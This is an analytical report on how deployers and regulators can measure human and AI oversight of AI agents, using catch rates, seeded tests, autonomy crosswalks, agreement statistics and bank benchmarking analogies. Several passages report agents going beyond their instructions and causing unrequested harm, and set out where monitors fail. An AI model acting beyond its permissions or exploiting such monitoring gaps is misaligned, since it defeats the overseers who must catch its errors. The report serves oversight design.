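People caught the smallest share of bad requests where those requests were rarest. This may be because someone who has just seen a bad request expects another. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants fixed 12 of 24 silent faults when the previous task had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those samples are small, and the four experiments differ in their tasks and participants. Anthropic's testers were not risking their own databases, so its result may understate how careful a developer would be at work. But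 if rarity is a large part of the explanation, a firm whose agent errs once in a hundred actions should expect a catch rate well below 60%.

### What approval rates can show

Anthropic also reports that users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts. The figure was 93% in an earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. By contrast, users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. Anthropic suggests that many people click through prompts by reflex, which fits its experiment. But the approval rate alone is weak evidence for this because, as Anthropic acknowledges, most commands are probably safe. Users may also reject plans more often than permission prompts because plans more often need changing.

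Many users avoid the prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files, found that inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative, with some reports involving both problems. For example, a prompt to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

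IMDA recommends that deployers track three indicators of whether oversight still works: the override rate, response times, and "outlier" reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from their colleagues'. It warns that a low override rate may mean reviewers are rubber-stamping. A low rate may also mean the agent is performing well, as two further firms, C and D, illustrate.

| | Firm C | Firm D |
|---|---|---|
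| Actions reviewed | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Errors by the agent | 100 (1%) | 400 (4%) |
| Share of errors caught | 80% | 20% |
| Overrides | 80 (0.8%) | 80 (0.8%) |
| Errors that slip through | 20 | 320 |

If reviewers never reject a correct action, then

*override rate = error rate × catch rate*

The override rate depends on both how often the agent errs and how often reviewers catch its errors. An auditor who compared only override rates would therefore judge these firms equal, although Firm D lets through 16 times as many errors. If Firm D's override rate fell to 0.4%, the auditor also couldn't tell from that alone whether its agent had improved or its reviewers had got worse.

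Wrong rejections also raise the override rate. If reviewers at both firms rejected 1% of correct actions, both rates would rise to about 1.8% without anyone catching another error. A regulator that set a minimum override rate would encourage wrong rejections, because the easiest way to reach the minimum is to reject some correct refunds.

Response times are useful mainly for identifying decisions made too quickly for the reviewer to have read the material. Nobody can read an order, a message and a photo in two seconds. A long response time is weaker evidence of a careful review, since the reviewer may have left the request open while doing something else. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Yet in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people who saw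 a statement of the combined effect decided faster than those who read the log, and approved no more unsafe requests. A firm should therefore compare times only for similar cases shown on the same screen. Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays constant, or that take no longer when the agent's work becomes more complex.

A reviewer whose rejection rate stands out may be the worst reviewer or the only one paying attention. Suppose nine reviewers each reject about 0.5% of refunds and a tenth rejects 3%. The tenth may be too strict, may handle all the foreign-currency refunds, or may be the only person who opens the orders. Assigning cases at random would rule out the foreign-currency explanation. Small samples also create false outliers. At an override rate of 0.8%, about one reviewer in five would reject nothing in 200 cases by chance.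 Comparing reviewers also can't detect rubber-stamping if all of them do it.

### Seeded tests

A seeded test measures the catch rate directly. The auditor places known-bad requests among real ones and counts how many the reviewers reject. Suppose an auditor plants 50 wrong refunds at each firm. Firm C's reviewers catch 40, or 80%, with a 95% interval of about 67% to 89%. Firm D's catch 10, or 20%, with an interval of about 11% to 33%. Fifty planted errors are enough to tell these firms apart, but too few to distinguish between catch rates of 80% and 70%.

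The auditor can then use the override count to estimate how many real errors got through. If *d* is the catch rate, then

*errors missed = errors caught × (1 − d) / d*

For Firm C this gives 80 × 0.2 / 0.8 = 20, and for Firm D 80 × 0.8 / 0.2 = 320. The ends of the two intervals give plausible ranges of about 10 to 40 for Firm C and about 160 to 630 for Firm D. These estimates assume that all 80 overrides were correct and that the planted errors were as hard to spot as real ones.

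That second assumption is hard to satisfy. In Yan's experiment, people who had to approve every action blocked a public post about the user's travels 79% of the time, but an unrequested call to the airport only 12% of the time. A firm could report either figure as its catch rate by planting only one kind of error. Copying errors that reviewers caught in the past doesn't solve this, because those are the ones people can spot. The tester should also use errors found in other ways, such as through customer complaints or a careful recheck of randomly chosen approvals, and should include each type roughly as often as it occurs.

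The planted errors should be rare as well. Fifty spread over 10,000 refunds add one bad request for every 200 refunds. If the auditor added all 50 to a single day with 200 refunds, one request in five would be a plant, and reviewers would soon become suspicious.

Reviewers may behave differently if they know about a test. Anthropic's testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not which behaviour the study measured. Once a firm starts telling reviewers what they missed, they will soon learn what it measures. The firm can instead announce that tests happen all year without saying when. If the announcement makes reviewers more careful, that is a benefit, provided the tests continue after the audit.

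Telling reviewers their results may help too. Participants in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues fixed 28% of silent faults in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions had done. The study had no comparison group without feedback, so practice may explain the improvement.

If a firm rewards reviewers only for catching planted bad requests, they can get a perfect score by rejecting everything, so the tester also has to count the correct requests they reject. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this monitoring is workplace surveillance, that an employer could reuse it to judge staff performance, and that people may start working towards the measure itself. They suggest responding to a missed plant with a break, a change of task or retraining.

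A planted action must also be harmless if the reviewer approves it. Anthropic changed only the text on the tester's screen, so the dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it. A refund team could get the same protection by giving each planted request a hidden code that makes the gateway block the payment whatever the reviewer decides. Using an invented customer and a bank account owned by the firm would limit the damage if the block failed. The firm should exclude planted requests from its ordinary override rate and prevent the agent from learning from reviewers' decisions about requests it never made. It also needs someone to answer the phone if a reviewer calls the invented customer.

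### Review assisted by AI

In Claude Code's auto mode, a separate AI system checks each action that could do harm and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Anthropic ran this check on the same 1,053 commands it had shown to its testers. The check blocked 937 (89%), including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers stopped only six commands that the check had allowed.

Requiring approval from both the AI check and a human reviewer would have raised the share of commands blocked only from 89.0% to 89.6%. People caught about 5% of the commands that the AI check missed, compared with 13.6% of all the commands. The ones it missed therefore seem to have been harder for people too, which would make a second reviewer much less useful.

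Anthropic built both the agent and the check and ran the comparison, and it benefits if customers let its agent work without interruption. The comparison also used clearly dangerous commands, which are a relatively easy test. On 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions, the version of the check in Anthropic's earlier post missed 17%, with a 95% range of about 9% to 30%. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check correctly identified the action as dangerous but misclassified it as approved by the user.

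Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found that 6.3% of those with manual approval involved serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The programmer Simon Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant approval, but points out that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment.

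When an AI system passes an action to a person instead of blocking it, the action is stopped only if that person rejects it. In Yan's study, a third group of 44 participants had an AI model that handled eight routine actions and referred the other ten to them, including all seven unrequested actions. Participants still approved 46% of the unrequested actions. If an AI system flags 89% of errors and a reviewer rejects only 20% of those it flags, the firm catches about 18% of its errors. An auditor should therefore plant errors at the start of the process and count how many get all the way through.

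AI reviewers also make mistakes, including some of the agent's if both use similar models. A persuasive explanation can mislead them too, so Anthropic removes the agent's messages from the input to its AI check. But AI reviewers don't tire, and a firm can test one on thousands of planted errors in an afternoon, though it has to repeat the test whenever the model changes. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that people review the actions. Its own results suggest that this will work poorly if those few requests are mixed in with hundreds of routine ones.

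### Accountability and the human in the loop

Some officials doubt that human approval is a good safeguard. Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reports that executives at the Bank of England and the FSB suggest retaining overall accountability is more important. Computer security specialists have reached a similar view as companies prepare to run thousands of agents, according to TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026).

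The experiments give this position considerable support. A reviewer who catches a fifth of errors provides little protection, but lets everyone else at the firm assume that somebody has checked. Gaube and colleagues warn of an illusion of control, in which people have the responsibility to prevent harm but not the means. A clerk with 20 seconds per refund and no access to the order is in that situation. A senior manager who must answer for every loss has a reason to find out whether the clerk's review works, and can change the review, lower the agent's limits or remove one of its tools.

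But accountability mostly takes effect after the harm. Disciplining a manager doesn't make a leaked medical file private again, and the threat of discipline deters only managers who expect someone to discover the failure. Managers also need to know what the regulator expects of them. Rundle argues in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) that AI exposes a gap in senior managers' accountability, and that the FCA's published examples of good practice do little to clarify what it expects.

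The evidence against approving single actions also doesn't apply to every kind of human oversight. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight of individual outputs from systemic oversight, in which people study many outputs together and redesign the system, and compliance oversight, which enforces legal and contractual duties. A reviewer who sees one refund at a time is unlikely to notice that the agent has underpaid 1,000 customers by 40 euros each, but an analyst could find the error in a morning by comparing a month of refunds with the returns policy.

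Accountability is a poor substitute for checking whether review works, because an accountable manager needs the results of those checks. In the ordinary statistics, the manager at Firm D can see only an override rate of 0.8%, the same as at Firm C. The FSB itself still recommends clear triggers for human approval in its final guidance, which came out five months after Alexander's article. Where the law entitles someone to a human decision, as the GDPR often does, a firm can't offer an accountable executive instead. It has to make the review good enough to change the outcome when the agent is wrong.

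## Comparing deployers on a common scale

A seeded test can show how well one deployer's reviewers work. A regulator that supervises 200 deployers also has to compare them, but each describes its oversight in its own words. The regulator can use a crosswalk, a table that translates each deployer's categories into one common scale. Universities use similar tables to compare exam grades from different countries.

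### Building a crosswalk

Two official documents take their scales from the same place, the five levels of autonomy that Feng and colleagues published through the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. Each level is named after the role left to the human. Mills (2026), in *AI and the future of retail financial services*, a review for the FCA's board, applies all five to customers and their money:

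- **Operator:** the customer asks the AI to summarise a product's terms.
- **Collaborator:** the customer and the AI compare savings accounts together.
- **Consultant:** the AI builds a plan for switching accounts and asks for the customer's preferences.
- **Approver:** the AI prepares a transfer and the customer signs it off.
- **Observer:** the AI carries out actions within agreed limits and the customer can check the log.

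IMDA reduced the five levels to four, from a person approving every action to a person only observing.

The Bank of England and the FCA used a different scale in their joint survey, reported in the Bank's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). DIGIT's *How autonomous are AI agents in UK finance?* (2026) lists the categories as decision support, action within predefined rules, conditional autonomy and broad autonomy. Deployers and providers also have their own schemes. Dayos sorts IT tickets into three tiers, and Tencent's CodeBuddy sets permissions by type of action, such as editing a file or running a command.

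The crosswalk below translates all five schemes into a scale based on how much a person has to approve.

| Scheme | Only a person acts | A person approves every action | A person approves some actions | No approval needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mills | Operator, collaborator, consultant | No equivalent | Approver | Observer |
| IMDA | No equivalent | Agent proposes, human operates | Agent and human collaborate; agent operates, human approves | Agent operates, human observes |
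| UK survey | Decision support | No equivalent | Conditional autonomy | Predefined rules; broad autonomy |
| CodeBuddy | No equivalent | File edits and commands, by default | No equivalent | Edits and commands the user has already allowed |
| Dayos | Tier 3 | Tier 2 | No equivalent | Tier 1 |

Several of these placements are debatable, and the reasons show what a crosswalk can and can't do.

### What the translation loses

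CodeBuddy and Dayos have no entry in the column for approving some actions because they grade individual actions, and each action either needs approval or doesn't. The other three schemes grade whole agents, so they need a category for agents that must get approval for some actions but not others. Most useful business agents will fall into this category. Firm A's agent pays a 300-euro refund on its own but waits for approval to pay 600 euros, and Firm B's agent works the same way with a higher limit. Both get the same label, as would an agent that needed approval only above 50,000 euros.

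Translating in the other direction is no easier. Dayos has one ticketing agent, but the agent's tiers fall into three columns. A regulator that wants one label could choose the column with the most tickets, "no approval needed", but that would leave out the 40% of tickets on which the agent can't act alone. The regulator could instead describe it as an agent that needs approval for some actions, which is accurate but would also fit an agent that acts alone on 99% of tickets.

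A common scale also has to specify that the approver is someone other than the person making the request, because an intruder would confirm their own request. In Dayos's Tier 1, only the employee who sent the ticket confirms the agent's solution, so the table lists this tier under "no approval needed". A firm could honestly report the same arrangement as approval of every action.

Even a single document can describe the same level in different ways. In the summary of his review, Mills describes the consultant level as one where the AI recommends and the human decides, but in a later chapter he describes it as one where the system carries out tasks and seeks guidance when necessary. An auditor relying on the summary would put the consultant under "only a person acts", as the table does, while one relying on the later chapter would put it at least two columns further right.

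The level numbers are even less comparable. Suppose a bank's agent prepares transfers and a person signs off each one. This is almost exactly Mills's example of the approver, his fourth level out of five. IMDA lists approval before any payment as an example of its second level out of four, where agent and human collaborate. The bank could therefore correctly report the same agent as "level 4" in London, using Mills's scale, and "level 2" in Singapore, using IMDA's.

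These levels don't show what the agent has permission to do. IMDA gives the example of two software engineering agents. One can search and read any file to diagnose a fault, but can't change files or reach outside systems. The other can browse the web, write code and release it to live systems. Both work without approval, so both belong in the last column, but only the second can take a website down. Mills likewise writes that an agent's significance for regulators depends on what it is allowed to do, how much it decides and where human approval sits. A crosswalk needs at least a second scale, covering permissions such as reading data, changing internal records or affecting outsiders.

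### Why levels cannot be averaged

Even with a crosswalk, a regulator that gives each firm an average score can miss differences between the firm's agents. Suppose two banks each have three agents on Mills's five levels. Bank E's agents are at levels 1, 1 and 5, for an average of about 2.3, and Bank F's are all at level 3.

| | Bank E | Bank F |
|---|---|---|
| Average with levels numbered 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 2.3 | 3 |
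| Average with levels numbered 1, 2, 3, 4, 10 | 4 | 3 |
| Agents that act without approval | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

With the usual numbering, Bank F appears to give its agents more autonomy than Bank E. Numbering the top level 10 instead of 5 keeps the levels in the same order but makes Bank E appear to give more. Neither numbering is better justified, because the scale establishes only that an observer has a smaller role than an approver, not how much smaller. The count in the last row doesn't depend on the numbering, and the regulator can also use it to see which bank to ask about which agent.

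### A more useful crosswalk

A crosswalk loses less information if it translates the rule for each kind of action separately and keeps the details that determine how strict the rule is. Firm A's entry for refunds might read "no approval until the customer's 30-day total passes 500 euros, then approval of each refund by a named employee". This is longer than "level 3", but a regulator could compare it with Firm B's entry and see the tenfold difference in the limit.

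The entry should also describe the settings the deployer actually uses. In CodeBuddy's row, a command moves to the last column as soon as a user permanently allows it, so a firm's entry can change within hours.

The regulator can report a range when a category could belong in more than one column. Suppose five of 20 firms clearly let an agent make payments without approval, and three more use a description that might mean the same thing. The share of firms that allow this is between 25% and 40%. Two people can find the doubtful descriptions by filling in the crosswalk separately and comparing their answers. If they disagree mainly about the word "collaborate", the regulator should ask firms a more precise question next time.

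### The British survey

In their fourth survey on AI in finance, the Bank of England and the FCA asked every firm to use the same categories, so the answers needed no translation onto a common scale. They published the results on 26 October 2026. The 196 firms that responded included banks, insurers and investment firms, and 105 of them completed the full version, which had detailed questions about agents. DIGIT reports that 80% of those 105 had deployed agents and another 14% planned to do so within a year.

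| What the firm's agents do | Share of respondents | Firms out of 105 |
|---|---|---|
| Support decisions | 80% | 84 |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% | 48 |
| Act with conditional autonomy, with human approval for certain actions | 22% | 23 |
| Start and carry out actions with limited real-time human involvement ("broad autonomy") | 2% | 2 |

The shares add up to 150% because a firm can have several kinds of agent. The firm counts are based on the assumption that each share is a percentage of all 105 respondents. If the shares were percentages of only the 84 firms with agents, the counts in the last three rows would be about 39, 18 and 2.

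The 80% figure may not hold for the other 91 firms. The share among all 196 could be anywhere from 43%, if none of those 91 had an agent, to 89%, if all of them did. Firms that use AI heavily may be more willing to answer a long questionnaire about it. The regulators present the results as evidence about the firms that took part.

A bigger difficulty is that firms had to classify themselves. Suppose Firms A and B were British insurers. Both firms' agents pay refunds under a fixed limit, which is action within predefined rules, and wait for approval of larger ones, which is conditional autonomy. A careful compliance officer would tick both boxes, while a busy one might tick only the first. Neither answer would include the firms' limits of 500 and 5,000 euros.

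The order of the categories is also doubtful, because the one that mentions human approval is conditional autonomy, which sounds more autonomous than predefined rules. An agent that follows a rule such as "pay every refund that meets the returns policy" has little discretion, but it could pay out a large sum without anyone's approval. The finding that only 2% of firms have broadly autonomous agents is therefore weak evidence that people approve most of what agents do, and better evidence that firms limit their agents' choices in advance.

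The British survey and one by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit organisation, may differ so much partly because of what "autonomy" means in each. CIO Dive reports that in June the Alliance found that 62% of financial services firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those firms gave them autonomy. In the British survey, the comparable share is 2.5% (2% divided by 80%) if only broad autonomy counts.

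If autonomy instead means any ability to act, all three categories of acting agents count. They cover at least 46% of respondents if they overlap completely and at most 70% if they don't overlap at all, or between 58% and 88% of the firms with agents. This looser definition could account for most of the gap between 2.5% and 93%. The two surveys also covered different firms.

The British regulators got a clearer answer when they asked about specific actions. No more than 9% of respondents used agents, or expected to within a year, for sensitive activities such as executing trades, starting payments or approving customer outcomes. For automated customer communications, 16% already used agents and 34% either did or planned to. Two firms are more likely to agree on whether an agent starts payments than on whether its autonomy is conditional. But a firm whose agent starts payments may require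 approval for all of them or none.

The survey also found that 94% of the firms that completed it in full had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring, and about half reported periodic reviews of their systems. If 80% of the firms have agents and 50% monitor their AI systems, at least 30%, or more than 30 of the 105 firms, must have agents without ongoing monitoring. A crosswalk built from firms' policies could make these firms look the same as firms that monitor their systems.

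### Closer supervision

The two previous surveys were in 2022 and 2024. If the regulators keep to that interval, a firm that loosened its rule the day after answering could go two years before it had to report the change. Mills recommends that the FCA build its own AI tools to support human supervisors and look for patterns across firms that no single firm can see. For example, if 30 banks used the same model to assess complaints, each might dismiss a slight rise in refusals, but a supervisor with data from all 30 could see that the rises began on the same day.

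The FCA already learns more about some firms than it could from a questionnaire. Its published examples of good and poor practice, which it updated on 1 December, come from discussions with industry, supervision, and AI Lab programmes such as AI Live Testing and the Supercharged Sandbox. Examples make it possible to compare two firms' practices without assigning either a level. But they don't measure how common each practice is, and firms that work with the AI Lab may be more careful than those that don't.

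### Measurement by providers

The company that supplies an agent's model can observe many deployers without asking them anything. For a February 2026 study, Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls made by customers who connect their own software to its models. Claude scored each call for risk from 1 (an error would have no consequences) to 10 (an error could cause substantial harm). It also scored autonomy from 1 to 10, giving low scores to agents that seemed to follow explicit instructions and high scores to those that seemed to work independently. Anthropic then grouped similar calls and averaged their scores.

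| Group of tool calls | Average risk | Average autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieving patients' medical records for users | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Releasing bug fixes to live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 1.7 | 7.6 |

Using two scores is better because a single autonomy scale would rank the meeting reminders far above the medical records. The method also applies the same standard to every customer, whereas 105 compliance officers may each apply a slightly different one.

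As with Banks E and F, the averages can still hide how the risk scores are distributed. The average risk of 3.6 for bug fixes could mean that every call scored 3 or 4, or that 29% of the calls scored 10 and the rest scored 1. A regulator would find the second case much more worrying.

Anthropic estimated that 80% of the calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval, and that 73% had a human in the loop in some way. About 8,000 calls (0.8%) appeared irreversible. An auditor would most like to know whether a person approved those calls, but the overall shares don't show this. About 270,000 calls had no apparent human involvement, and these could include all 8,000 or none of them.

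"In the loop in some way" also covers people who are involved in the work but may not be checking it, such as someone who types in a password for the agent. Anthropic examined why its coding agent, Claude Code, stops to consult its user. It stopped to offer a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, to ask for missing passwords or other access in 12%, and to get approval or confirmation before an action in only 11%.

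Anthropic's sample counts tool calls rather than deployers, so it gives more weight to agents that take many small steps. Suppose two firms' agents each do one job. The first firm's coding agent makes 300 calls, all with a person involved, and the second firm's payment agent makes three, with nobody involved. A person is then involved in 99% of the calls but at only one of the two firms. Software engineering is overrepresented in the sample for this reason, so the 73% can't be read as the share of businesses that supervise their agents.

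A provider may also miss the oversight it is trying to measure. Suppose Firm A's agent runs on Claude. When the agent requests a 600-euro refund, Firm A's gateway holds the request until an employee approves it. Anthropic receives the request but may have no record of the approval, so the refund can look unsupervised. A competitor whose employees approve refunds by typing "yes" in the chat with the agent would appear more careful, even if it had the same rule. Anthropic acknowledges that customers may review actions in ways it can't observe.

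Anthropic also can't always tell whether an action was real. The group with the highest average risk, at 6.0, involved hiding code in ordinary-looking software to steal access keys. Anthropic believes many such calls were tests of the model, and it doesn't know whether any of the cryptocurrency trades went through.

Anthropic can follow whole sessions of its own product, Claude Code, which allows other measures of autonomy, such as how long the agent works before it stops. The median was about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Time is easy to measure and has the same unit everywhere, so it can be averaged. But a faster model would finish the same job sooner and seem less autonomous, even though its supervision had not changed.

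Another measure is how often people step in. Among Anthropic's staff, this fell from 5.4 times per session to 3.3 between August and December 2025. As with a falling override rate, the agent may have improved or people may have paid less attention. Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled over the same months, which supports the first explanation. A regulator comparing two deployers would need a similar measure of success for each.

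Provider data is of limited use for checking a particular firm. To protect privacy, Anthropic's researchers couldn't read the conversations, and they left out groups with too few calls or customers. A dangerous practice at a single deployer is therefore unlikely to show up in the results. The study also covers only one provider's models, so a bank that used Claude for emails and another company's model for payments would be only partly visible. Its data comes from late 2025 and early 2026, so it predates many of the agents firms now use.

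Deployers could close some of these gaps by sending the provider a short record of whether a person had approved each call. Anthropic could then tell Firm A's approved refunds from unapproved ones. But the provider would again be relying on the deployer's account, so an auditor would have to compare a sample of those records with the approvals in Firm A's log.

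## Giving every deployer the same cases

A crosswalk loses information because it translates each deployer's own words. A regulator can avoid much of that translation by describing the same actions to every deployer and asking what its rule requires for each. Unlike seeded tests, which test the reviewers, these common cases test the rules. The regulator then measures how far the answers agree, asks deployers with unusual answers to explain them, and checks whether live systems treat such actions as the deployers said.

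### Writing and classifying the cases

A case has to include every fact that a sensible rule might depend on. "The agent deletes a customer's record" is too short, because the answer may depend on backups. A better version is: "The agent deletes the record of a customer who last ordered in 2021. The newest backup is a day old and expires in five days. The customer has no open complaint." A second case could change only the last fact, so that the customer is disputing a bill. If a deployer gives the same answer to both, its rule probably doesn't depend on disputes.

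Nannini and colleagues list concrete actions for common kinds of agent, which a regulator could turn into cases. For example, a customer-service agent modifies an order, a recruitment agent drafts a rejection email, and a finance agent checks an invoice against a purchase order and triggers the payment. Deployers should classify only the actions their agents could take, so a shoe shop would not need to classify software releases.

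At each deployer, two employees should classify the cases separately and note which part of the rule they applied. They should also be able to answer that the rule doesn't cover a case. If they disagree on 15 cases out of 100, the rule is unclear, and the regulator should find out why before comparing that deployer with others.

### Cohen's kappa

Suppose Firms A and B have extended their rules to cover everything their agents do, and both classify the same 100 cases.

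| | Firm B requires approval | Firm B doesn't | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A requires approval | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Firm A doesn't | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| Total | 35 | 65 | 100 |

The firms agree on 75 cases, but they would agree on many even if they answered at random. Firm A requires approval in 50% of cases and Firm B in 35%. By chance, both would require it in 0.5 × 0.35 = 17.5% of cases and neither would in 0.5 × 0.65 = 32.5%, which makes 50% in total. Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, measures how much of the remaining agreement the firms achieved:

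*kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)*

Here, kappa is (0.75 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.5. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Kappa is useful because easy cases inflate the simple percentage. Suppose most of the 100 cases are trivial, such as looking up a shop's opening hours. Both firms require approval in two cases, neither does in 92, and each firm alone does in three. They agree on 94% of cases, but on only two of the eight where at least one firm requires approval. Kappa is 0.37, lower than before. Because kappa depends on the mix of cases, a regulator should compare kappas only when they come from the same set.

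Firm A is the stricter firm in 20 of the 25 disagreements and Firm B in five, a pattern that kappa doesn't show. If a fair coin toss decided which firm was stricter in each disagreement, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 250 tries.

Firm A is stricter on these cases, but that result depends partly on the choice of cases. Suppose 15 of Firm A's 20 cases are refunds between 500 and 5,000 euros, and all five of Firm B's are deletions. Replacing ten of those refunds with ten deletions like Firm B's would change the split to 10 and 15, making Firm B look stricter. The regulator should set the mix of cases before it sees any firm's rule, and report refunds and deletions separately.

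With 40 deployers there are 780 pairs, too many to examine one by one. It is easier to compare each deployer's answers with the most common answer to each case.

### Weighted kappa for ordered tiers

The two-way table combines live monitoring and review afterwards because neither is approval. Separating them gives three ordered tiers for the same 100 cases.

| | Firm B: review afterwards | Firm B: live monitoring | Firm B: approval |
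|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A: review afterwards | 25 | 6 | 1 |
| Firm A: live monitoring | 4 | 10 | 4 |
| Firm A: approval | 5 | 15 | 30 |

The firms now give the same answer in 65 cases, and ordinary kappa is 0.47. But it counts a disagreement between approval and live monitoring as heavily as one between approval and review afterwards. Weighted kappa takes the size of each disagreement into account:

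*weighted kappa = 1 − (average gap observed / average gap expected by chance)*

In 29 cases the firms are one tier apart and in six they are two apart, so the average gap is (29 × 1 + 6 × 2) / 100 = 0.41 tiers. Random answers with the same totals would give an average gap of 0.94. Weighted kappa is therefore 1 − 0.41 / 0.94, or about 0.56.

Many analysts square the gaps, so a two-tier disagreement counts four times as much as a one-tier disagreement. This raises the result to 0.65 for the same answers. Choosing the weights means judging how much worse the larger disagreement is, and the order of the tiers doesn't determine that. A regulator should publish its weights before the exercise and the full table afterwards.

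### Explanations, live systems and adequacy

A deployer's answers may be unusual for a good reason, such as an agent that rarely makes mistakes, or a bad one, such as weak reviewers.

The auditor also has to check the answers against the software. If the auditor sends Firm A's 50 approval cases through a copy of its gateway and six go ahead without approval, the software doesn't match the firm's answers in those six cases. A gateway could recognise test customers, so the auditor should also look for similar actions in the ordinary log.

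If Firm B doesn't require approval in any of those six cases either, the firms agree in practice on 81 cases instead of 75, and kappa rises to 0.61. Agreement has increased because a fault in Firm A's software made Firm A as lax as Firm B in those six cases.

Two firms can agree on every case and still both have inadequate oversight rules. If both kept a provider's default settings, they would have a kappa of 1, even if the defaults let an intruder reset an employee's password. Two firms can also disagree without either being wrong, since firms with different error rates can reasonably set different thresholds. Giving firms the same cases helps a regulator decide which rules to question, but the regulator needs evidence about errors and harm to judge whether those rules are adequate.

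### How bank supervisors did it

Bank supervisors faced a similar problem. Banks must fund part of their lending with capital, such as shareholders' money, which absorbs losses. The amount required depends on their risk-weighted assets. A loan of 100 million euros with a risk weight of 50% counts as 50 million, so a bank with a capital ratio of 10% holds 5 million of capital against it. Many large banks estimate these risks with their own models, which supervisors approve. Lower estimates reduce the capital a bank needs, so it has an incentive to underestimate risk, much as a deployer has an incentive to call an action low-risk.

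The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, published three studies of this problem in 2013. In each, banks applied their own models to the same hypothetical portfolios, so differences in the results couldn't come from what the banks owned.

The largest exercise concerned loans. In the Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (July 2013), 32 banks from 13 jurisdictions assessed a list of governments, banks and large companies. Each bank gave estimates only for borrowers it was exposed to, so the answers reflected models in use. The Committee compared each bank's risk weight for a borrower with the median across banks.

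The study then estimated how much the differences in risk weights affected banks' capital ratios. Suppose a bank has 100 billion euros of risk-weighted assets and 10 billion of capital, a ratio of 10%. Loans of the kind tested make up 40 billion of those assets, and the bank's risk weights on them are 20% below the median. At median weights, the 40 billion would become 40 / 0.8 = 50 billion, and the ratio would fall to 10 / 110, or 9.1%. In the study, 22 of the 32 banks would have stayed within one percentage point of 10%. The largest fall would have been 2.2 points and the largest rise 1.8.

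These differences arose for identical borrowers. In a separate analysis of more than 100 banks' actual portfolios, the Committee attributed up to three quarters of the variation in credit risk weights to differences in what the banks held. A regulator that compared only deployers' approval rates would face the same problem, since a firm might approve more actions because its agent does riskier work.

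The banks largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier than others, but not on how risky they were. Firms A and B may differ in the same way, since both treat a larger refund as riskier but one firm's limit is ten times the other's. A regulator could therefore ask deployers to rank the cases as well as classify them. If two deployers rank the cases alike, the regulator should ask how they chose their thresholds, and if they rank them differently, which harms each one counts.

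The Committee also looked for the source of the differences by replacing one estimate at a time. When it gave every bank the median estimate of how much of a loan would be lost in a default, the spread in risk weights fell by 70% for governments and by 30–35% for companies. A regulator could do the same with the cost formula for thresholds by giving every deployer the median error rate and measuring how much of the difference in their limits disappears.

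Supervisors visited 12 of the banks. Some outliers had estimated the risk of large, highly rated companies from data on medium-sized ones, and others had too few losses to learn from and relied on expert judgement. The Committee concluded that an outlier's estimates are not necessarily wrong, and that supervisors would have to investigate each case.

The other two studies covered trading. The Basel Committee's *Report on the regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets for market risk* (January 2013) tested 15 banks and attributed about a quarter of the variation in a diversified portfolio to multipliers imposed by supervisors. The Committee's follow-up, *Second report on risk-weighted assets for market risk* (December 2013), tested 17 banks on more complex portfolios. For the two most diversified portfolios, the standard deviation of the implied capital requirement was between 24% and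 30% of the mean. The vast majority of the variation in this second test came from the banks' modelling choices. Aligning three technical choices, including how many years of data to use, removed about a third of the variation in one common measure of risk.

### The European exercises since then

The European Banking Authority (EBA) runs similar exercises every year. In the 2025 exercise, 43 banks valued the same instruments and estimated the risk of the same portfolios (*Results from the 2025 Market Risk Benchmarking Exercise*, 2026). The EBA measures dispersion by dividing the gap between the upper and lower quartiles by their sum. If the quartiles are 86 and 114, for example, dispersion is 28 / 200 = 14%.

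| Risk measure | What it estimates | 2020 | 2021 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value at risk | A loss that the portfolio should rarely exceed | 18% | 27% | 14% |
| Stressed value at risk | The same, using data from a period of market stress | 29% | 31% | 27% |
| Incremental risk charge | Losses from defaults and downgrades | 49% | 43% | 43% |

The gap between banks has narrowed on the simplest measure, though the change looks smaller when measured from 2020 instead of 2021. Banks still differ widely on defaults and downgrades, so giving firms the same cases for years does not necessarily bring their answers closer together.

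Some of the apparent disagreement came from unclear instructions. Dispersion in the banks' valuations of foreign exchange instruments fell from 19% to 3% in a year, mainly because the EBA clarified how to record one type of contract. A regulator of AI agents should therefore test its cases on a few deployers first, or it may mistake unclear wording for a difference in rules.

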